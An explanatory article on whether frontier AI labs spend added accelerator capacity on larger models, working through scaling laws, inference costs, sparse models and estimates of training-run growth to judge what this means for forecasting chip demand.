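# Do frontier AI labs turn new compute into larger models, and what does that mean for accelerator demand?

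## The claim and how to test it

Accelerators are computer chips specialised for AI arithmetic. They do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as the leading examples. Frontier labs, the few developers of the most capable models, are among the heaviest users of accelerators: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

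Forecasts of accelerator demand often assume that a frontier lab with more computing power, or compute, will train a larger model. This assumes both that the lab will use all the compute it gets and that it will use that compute for larger models. Either can be true without the other, and the distinction matters a good deal for chip sales.

### What labs do with accelerators

A language model is made of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a larger model has more of them. Language models process and generate text in short pieces called tokens. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at a numerical precision common in training. Because chips differ so much in speed, a convenient unit for a whole fleet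 is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For a released model, these two stages make up the final training run. A lot of other work comes before that run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. The compute used for this work and the final run is the lab's R&D compute. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, whether for paying customers or the lab's own staff.

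Published figures for "training compute" usually cover only part of this. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* includes each model's pre-training and later fine-tuning, but not the experiments.

The boundaries between these categories are also loose. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. Peter Hoeschele, who ran OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, said at an event that The Information covered: "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." Hoeschele said that OpenAI's models now ideally sample and train continuously. The categories are still useful for accounting, but the share assigned to each depends partly on how they are defined.

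### Three versions of the claim

The weak version says that labs use all their added capacity, for any purpose. Capacity here means the chips a lab can run, including rented ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Evidence for this version would include short delays between delivery and first use, rationing of customers, internal queues for chips and rising rental prices. Several of these signs appeared in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the year's rise in the hourly price of AI chips at around 30%. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company's most intense internal conversations were about who gets compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than costs were falling and that the industry lacked the compute to meet full demand. Executives who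 are raising money for data centres have a reason to exaggerate scarcity, so the price rise is better evidence than the testimony.

Chips in storage, or powered chips with no work assigned to them, would count against the weak version. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes Microsoft's chief executive as saying that, without enough power close to finished buildings, a company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it can't plug in. Capital expenditure is a poor substitute for a count of working chips because it also covers leases, power contracts and upkeep.

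Low utilisation, meaning that a chip achieves a small share of its peak speed, does not necessarily mean that the chip is idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. A chip running at 25% of its peak speed is still in use, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is lower in experiments than in final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. The weak version of the claim depends on the share of a chip's available hours that it spends on assigned work.

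The answer can also depend on whether we look at one lab or at the labs as a group. In 2026 SpaceXAI rented out its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Elon Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The deal is evidence against the weak version for SpaceXAI alone, since it had more capacity than it chose to use, but evidence for it across the group, because a rival took all of that capacity. The group result matters more for forecasting chip sales.

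The middle version says that a lab's largest training runs grow in step with its capacity. The compute in a run is a product of four quantities:

run compute = peak speed of the fleet × share of the fleet on the run × utilisation × duration

The middle version amounts to the claim that the last three factors, multiplied together, stay roughly constant, so a fleet three times as fast yields a run three times as large. Matching growth rates over several years would support this, while runs that persistently grew more slowly than the fleet would count against it. Runs can outgrow the fleet only for a while, because a run cannot use more than all of a lab's chips and no lab wants to wait years for it to finish. In a 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that such a temporary phase could explain why the largest runs grew faster before about 2018 than afterwards,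 because early experiments had been small relative to the compute available.

The middle version should be tested against the growth of a lab's own fleet, since the claim is about what a lab does with its chips. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). World AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If frontier runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they are growing at roughly the same rate as OpenAI's fleet and faster than the world's. Missing data is a harder problem. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of the gaps are among the newest leading models, which matter most to forecasters.

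The strong version of the claim is that each increase in compute capacity leads to a model with more parameters. A series of flagship models whose parameter counts rose after each expansion would support it. One clear exception would refute it, although the weaker claim that this usually happens could still hold despite several.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a lab can use more compute without adding parameters by training on more text. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both came in a 70-billion-parameter size, although Llama 3 took more compute to train. This example doesn't refute the strong version of the claim, because the test has to compare a lab's largest models,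 and Meta later released a Llama with 405 billion parameters.

Even then the test is rough. Labs often keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders infer them from how fast a model produces text and what the lab charges for it. Erdil used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two, so only large changes in size will show up reliably. A lab may also train a very large model, keep it private, and use its output to train a smaller one. Erdil thought GPT-4o was probably trained using a larger model, though that larger model may have been a released one. A fall in the size of a lab's products is therefore good evidence about the models it releases but weaker evidence about the models it trains.

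None of the three versions of the claim implies another. A lab could leave some chips idle and still train a larger model with the rest. It could also add parameters but train on fewer tokens, so that the run used the same amount of compute.

### A lab that triples its chips and shrinks its model

Suppose a lab has 100,000 accelerators in one year and 300,000 identical ones in the next. The invented numbers below show how the lab uses its chips during the final training run. The run lasts equally long and achieves the same utilisation in both years, and all of each model's parameters are active.

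| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the fleet | 100,000 | 300,000 | ×3 |
| On the final training run | 20,000 | 30,000 | ×1.5 |
| On experiments and data generation | 40,000 | 120,000 | ×3 |
| On inference | 40,000 | 150,000 | ×3.75 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | none |
| Parameters of the released model | 1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | ×0.5 |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion | ×3 |

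The weak version holds because every chip is busy. The middle version fails because the final run has grown by half while the fleet has tripled. The strong version also fails, because the new model has half as many parameters. If the lab had instead used 60,000 chips to train the same small model on 60 trillion tokens, the run would have tripled along with the fleet. The middle version would then have held, but the strong version would still have failed.

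Forecasting the lab's second-year fleet from its final training run or its parameter count would have produced far too low a number. In the first year, the lab had five accelerators for every one on the final run. Applying that ratio to the second year's run gives a fleet of 150,000, half the true number. Scaling the fleet with the parameter count gives 50,000. Demand for chips depends on total use, and the final run is one part of it (a small part, in the few companies where Denain and Wu could estimate it). So if only the weak version is true, a forecast must also include experiments and inference. If the middle version is true, the growth of training runs is a usable shortcut. Parameter counts would help predict chip sales only if the strong version were true, and even then they don't measure how many people use the model.

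OpenAI came close to the invented case in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. But OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The estimates are uncertain because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute and the spending figures come from press reports.

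Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now has the highest training-compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A test that stopped at GPT-5 would have counted against the middle version of the claim, but one that ran a year longer would have been more favorable to it, so a fair test has to span several model releases.

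### Correlation and cause

If capacity and training runs grew at the same rate, that would not show that available chips cause larger models, because two other explanations would produce much the same chart. A lab may plan a larger run first and then order chips for it. Or it may expect more customers and revenue, and so both order chips and train a better model.

The timing of orders makes the problem worse, because the chips that arrive today reflect an earlier forecast that already included the models the lab meant to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a lab has to guess its future demand before it buys. Brockman said OpenAI estimates demand for the capability it expects to have in 6, 12 and 18 months.

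Parallel growth in compute and revenue doesn't show that compute drives revenue. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reports that the company's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concluded that more compute would have brought faster adoption. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if OpenAI had simply ordered compute to match the revenue it expected. Friar also writes that revenue pays for the next round of compute, so in that account the influence runs both ways. In July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), also by Friar, listed usage, customer commitments, utilisation and revenue among the grounds for investment, along with progress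 in the models.

Better evidence comes from cases where a lab ends up with more or less compute than it planned for. Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of how this can happen. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and expects to use half for inference and half for training. The total is fixed in advance, but the split depends on customer demand, so research gets more than half if sales fall short of the forecast and less if they exceed it. These forecasting errors change the compute available for training for reasons that have little to do with the next model's design. If labs with disappointing sales then did unusually large training runs, that would be evidence that spare chips cause larger runs. Amodei's remarks suggest the effect might be modest. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and Amodei expected each extra dollar spent there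 to be worth much less than the ones before it.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment so far. The deal gave the company access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month, far faster than the usual planning cycle. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding product on paid plans, dropped a peak-hours restriction for some subscribers and raised limits for developers. It announced no larger model. This fits the weak version of the claim well and doesn't support the strong one. But it is only one case, and Anthropic sought the chips because it had been rationing customers' usage, so higher limits were to be expected. Chips are also interchangeable up to a point, so new capacity for customers can free older capacity for training, which Anthropic would not mention in a notice about usage limits.

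The forecast depends on what causes larger training runs. If available chips lead to larger runs, a forecaster can predict run size from chip production. If expected revenue drives both chip orders and run size, a glut of cheap chips would not by itself bring larger models, and a fall in expected revenue would cut orders however well the models were improving.

The test of the three versions starts with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its parameters, data and compute. They predict how a lab should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and the measured growth of models and training runs can confirm or contradict that prediction. The next step is to estimate how much computing capacity labs hold, how they use it and how much compute users will demand. These estimates are inputs to the forecast of accelerator demand, which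 chip supply, money and policy also limit. Past forecasts, including a 2018 extrapolation of training compute, give some idea of how large the errors could be.

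## What scaling laws recommend when compute grows

A lab with a fixed amount of training compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. It can use scaling laws to calculate this trade-off. Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) and fit a formula to the results. They use the formula to predict the loss of models that are too expensive to train as experiments.

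### The best size for a training budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic involved. Running a model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

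training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. In their fit, the best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model had about 5.4 times the parameters but trained on only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers followed this pattern for about two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In that period, it was fair to say that labs put new compute mostly into larger models, as the theory recommended.

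In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

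Their formula for the loss has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error due to limited size and the third is the error due to limited training. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. With compute C fixed, D must equal C/6N, so a larger model reduces the second term but increases the third. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference to the sum, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

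best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

Substituting the rule of 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N) into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size N is the square root of C/120. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the best size at a budget of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 650 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, it is about 2 trillion parameters, trained on 41 trillion tokens. The model grows only 3.2-fold, and making it ten times larger would take a hundred times the compute.

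More recent work has mostly confirmed this rate of growth. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts behind the Chinchilla result were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that α and β are both about one third for today's language models, whatever text they train on, which would fix the exponent at one half. The Chinchilla runs and a newer public set of runs called Farseer both fit this prediction well.

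The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors for models trained on far too much or far too little text for their size, because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. They added one constant that lets the two interact, which cut the prediction errors substantially. In their fits to the Farseer data, the optimal ratio for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is several hundred tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and a few dozen under the new one. Both numbers are long extrapolations, since the largest run in the main Farseer grid was about 5,000 times smaller.

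The table shows what each fit implies for a tenfold increase in training compute.

| Fit | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | ×5.4 | ×1.9 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, three methods | ×2.9 to ×3.2 | ×3.2 to ×3.5 |
| Liu and Gore | ×3.2 | ×3.2 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer data | ×3.6 | ×2.8 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | ×2.9 | ×3.4 |

Apart from Kaplan's 2020 result, the fits all put the growth in parameters at around threefold. Later reanalyses traced most of the gap between Kaplan's result and Chinchilla's to details such as which parameters each team counted and how it tuned its training runs. The fits therefore give a fairly clear rate of growth for the best model size, but only a vague estimate of the size itself.

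### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

The calculation so far leaves out the compute used to serve the model after training. Serving takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Serving therefore uses more compute than training once users have run more than three times as many tokens through the model as it saw in training. For the 650-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is about 39 trillion tokens. OpenAI would have needed about 13 months to process that many at the rate its chief executive, Sam Altman, once reported, 100 billion tokens a day.

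In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least training and serving compute combined. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training takes about 29% more compute, but serving compute falls from 6.0 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the total falls by 28%.

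The same reasoning applies to the larger model. With Liu and Gore's exponents, limited model size and limited data contribute equally to the loss at the training optimum. Halving the model raises the size term by 26%, and lowering the data term by the same amount takes about 2.5 times as much training text. The next table compares three models with the same predicted loss, each serving 100 trillion tokens. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

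| | 645 billion parameters | 323 billion | 161 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 13 trillion | 32 trillion | 184 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.0 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Serving compute | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Total | 17.9 | 12.6 | 21.0 |

Halving the model's size saves about 30% of the total compute for training and serving, but quartering it adds more training compute than it saves in serving. A model less than an eighth of the original size could not reach the same loss with any amount of training text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general break-even point as the extra training compute divided by the compute saved on each token served. Here the half-size model breaks even after serving about 18 trillion tokens. A lab has to choose the size before it knows how much people will use the model, so if it overestimates demand, it can end up with a model too small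 to minimize total compute.

Developers train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this overtraining as a deliberate way to get a model that is cheap to run. The returns are probably lower than the standard formula implies. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that more text kept helping across that range, but that formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit at extreme ones.

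Reasoning models strengthen the case for small sizes, because they spend more compute on each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that attempts each question several times and succeeds if any attempt is right. For the same serving budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. With this included, the best model was much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla rule. The models tested all had fewer than 1 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the direction of the effect is more likely to hold at the frontier than its magnitude.

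Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* extends this argument to total compute. Longer training is one of several ways to use more training compute and less inference compute. As a rule of thumb, using ten times more of one can replace about 90% of the other without changing the quality of the answers. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could instead use 10 on each, cutting its total from 101 to 20. The total is lowest when the two are equal, and moderate changes in the tradeoff don't shift the best split much. If ten times the training compute saved 99% of the inference compute instead of 90%, the best split would be two-thirds training and one-third inference. In the table above, the half-size model's total compute is close to the lowest possible, and it uses nearly the same amount for training and serving.

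If this is right, a lab that expects three times as much use should also do about three times as much training. This supports the middle version of the claim but not the strong one, because much of the added training goes into improving a model of modest size. According to Epoch AI, if the argument fails, the most likely reason is that labs run out of ways to save inference compute by training more. Inference could then outgrow training indefinitely.

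### Sparse models and the memory to serve them

Most of these calculations assume dense models, but leading developers now mostly build mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Compute then depends on the number of parameters active for each token, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total number.

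Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a recent example, has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with the same total size would have needed 24 times as much compute for the same data. The training data came to about 700 tokens per active parameter but only 29 per total parameter, so whether the model looks heavily overtrained depends on which parameters we count.

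*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that, when the amount of training text was fixed, total parameters alone predicted performance better than active parameters alone, with a fit of 0.93 versus 0.64. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, finds that the best share of parameters to activate falls as the total grows. A lab can therefore add parameters faster than the square-root rule suggests, and can even add them without extra training compute. That makes the strong version of the claim easier to satisfy, but makes parameter counts a worse guide to how many chips a lab needs.

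Hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that, counting only FLOP, the sparsest model within the range of its data was always the best. However, very sparse models use chips poorly because the chips spend more time moving data between experts. On a budget of four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days, the sparsest design could not finish its planned training in time, and a less sparse model had a lower predicted loss.

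Memory limits the size of model that a lab can serve cheaply. All the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have to sit in fast memory, because those that one token doesn't use will be needed for other users' tokens. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte, plus the memory needed for users' conversations. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with very fast links between them, has about 14 terabytes, and a 256-chip group of Google's Ironwood TPUs has about 50. Developers can also spread a model across many ordinary servers, as DeepSeek did when it ran its V3 model on groups of 320 GPUs, so memory affects the cost and speed of serving a large model more than whether a lab can serve it at all.

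Model size therefore depends on which chips a lab gets as well as how many. A lab that doubles its stock of eight-chip servers can serve more people, but it can't serve a much larger model more cheaply. If it replaces those servers with large linked systems, a model several times the size may become affordable to serve, even if the fleet's total speed hardly changes. A jump in parameter counts after a new generation of hardware would be partly due to memory, and a forecaster who attributed it all to added compute would overestimate how much models will grow with the next expansion.

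### A use for compute that needs no larger model

A lab can also spend its compute on post-training. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6 without adding any parameters. A smaller version, with 310 billion parameters, improved from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, finishing well above the larger model's starting score. This is only one benchmark, and coding was among the skills the training targeted, so gains elsewhere may be smaller. Still, given these results, OpenAI's decision to put its effort into post-training a smaller model for GPT-5 makes sense.

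Reinforcement learning can absorb a lot of compute because it started from a low base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Growth that fast can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a lab's training compute.

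Post-training also reaches a ceiling. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Better methods or a larger model could raise the ceiling. Post-training may therefore only delay the move to a larger model, since adding parameters becomes the better use of compute once the curve flattens.

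### Diminishing returns and competition

Each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before. In Liu and Gore's account, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power of minus one sixth, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and halving it takes 64 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured total loss, including the part that training cannot remove, and found that ten times the compute reduced it by about 11%.

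Loss is only a proxy for the usefulness that customers pay for. Sardana and colleagues found that each further reduction in loss brought a larger improvement on their benchmarks. A small reduction in loss could therefore make a model noticeably more useful, especially for long tasks in which one mistake spoils the result. But they observed this pattern in models with at most 6 billion parameters, and it can't continue forever because benchmark scores have a maximum.

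Competition can make a small improvement in a model worth a lot of money, because customers can switch fairly easily and many will pay for the best one. Suppose a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue spends $1 billion on a training run. If the better model raises revenue by 5%, or prevents rivals from taking that much, the run recovers its cost within a year, before counting the cost of serving the extra customers. The cost of the run doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a larger business needs a smaller improvement to justify it.

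This is a reason to train a better model, though not necessarily a larger one. The lab could instead spend the $1 billion on reinforcement learning, on experiments that make later runs more efficient, or on faster service and lower prices. Rivals may also catch up within months, which leaves less time for the run to earn back its cost. Competition is therefore a clearer reason to keep using a lot of compute than to train a model of any particular size.

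### Which version theory supports

The middle version has the best theoretical support, because more training keeps improving a model and the cheapest way to meet growing demand is usually to increase training and inference together. That argument holds only if "training" includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and only while labs can still use extra training to save on inference.

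The strong version has weaker support. The electrical power of OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If its largest training run had grown at the same rate, the best dense model under the Chinchilla rule would have had about 1.7 times as many parameters each year. Heavy use and more reinforcement learning would lower that figure, while sparser designs and larger systems of linked accelerators would raise the total parameter count. Model size could therefore stall or even fall while the fleet grows rapidly.

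Scaling laws are less informative about the weak version, because they take a lab's compute as given and assume that the lab uses it. They do suggest that a lab will rarely lack a worthwhile use for chips it has already paid for, since the gains from more training shrink without reaching zero. This is a weaker reason to buy more chips, because the gains from a new chip have to cover its full price.

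## Have models and training runs grown?

If the theory is right, training runs should have grown roughly in step with labs' capacity, while models grew more slowly and sometimes shrank. Checking this requires figures that labs rarely publish. OpenAI has not given a parameter count for a flagship model since GPT-3 in 2020, so most available figures are outside estimates, and some are little better than guesses.

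### How outsiders estimate training compute

The most reliable method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, estimates training compute at about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token. This works for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published its parameter and token counts. The 405 billion parameters and slightly more than 15 trillion tokens come to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a closed model, an analyst can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from an AI news site, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. If utilisation was about one third, then

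25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 8.2 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure in Epoch AI's database, but the utilisation is a guess. The typical range for large runs, 30% to 50%, would give 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵.

When even the hardware is secret, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute that would produce the closed model's score. It takes the median of these results as its estimate. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

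These methods can give very different estimates. Epoch AI estimated from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores that the model was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. At 30% utilisation, that comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 4 to 20 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so the higher range is probably more accurate.

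The database labels each estimate by its margin of error. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Estimates of training compute for closed models have become scarce since early 2025, largely because inferring it from benchmark scores stopped working. Reasoning models score higher when they use more compute on each question, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Better training methods also distort the estimates, because a newer model can reach a given score with less training compute than the older models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no estimate for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or for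 Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

Labs occasionally reveal details about their training runs. In March 2025, Anthropic told Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much bigger.

### The growth of the largest runs

The best evidence covers the years before estimates became scarce. Epoch AI analyzed models released up to May 2024 and found that training compute grew about four- to fivefold a year, however it grouped the models.

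| Models | Period, to May 2024 | Growth in training compute per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | ×4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest so far at each date | from 2018 | ×4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models so far | from mid-2020 | ×5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest | from 2017 | ×5 | 3 to 10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | from 2012 | ×5 | 4 to 6 |
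| Meta's largest | from 2015 | ×7 | 5 to 10 |

The rates depend somewhat on which models are included. The figure of 4.2 leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3.

To check a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would use 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within those ranges. In a more recent summary, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6.

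Each whole-number step in OpenAI's early model versions brought roughly 100 times as much training compute. The annual growth rate depends on the gap between releases. A hundredfold increase every three years means 4.6-fold growth a year, close to the general trend, while one every two years means tenfold growth a year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that expanding capacity tenfold every year was unrealistic.

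SpaceXAI then took the record with Grok-3, released in February 2025, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed that July at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. That is 3.9-fold growth a year since GPT-4, just below the trend.

The compute used in the largest known training run has since grown much more slowly. Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than double the figure for Grok 4, which came 14 months earlier. The trend would have given a five- to sixfold rise over that time. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed or some of those runs are missing from the record. With so few estimates, it is hard to tell which.

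GPT-6 Astra also fell far short of the pattern of hundredfold growth per generation, which implied about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5 and 2 × 10²⁹ for GPT-6. Its training used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4's, less than half of what the pattern implied for GPT-5.

### How much came from longer runs

A run can use more compute without more chips if it lasts longer. Epoch AI found that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If compute grew fivefold a year, the other factors, mainly more and faster chips, together grew about 3.6-fold. A forecaster who assumed that the number of chips used for the largest run grew as fast as its compute would overestimate demand, even before allowing for faster chips.

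This source of growth has a limit, because a lab that starts a very long run commits itself to old methods and hardware. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to compute, but with worse chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate of g per year, a run lasting T years yields useful compute proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

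This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which multiply to 4.05-fold. Then g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

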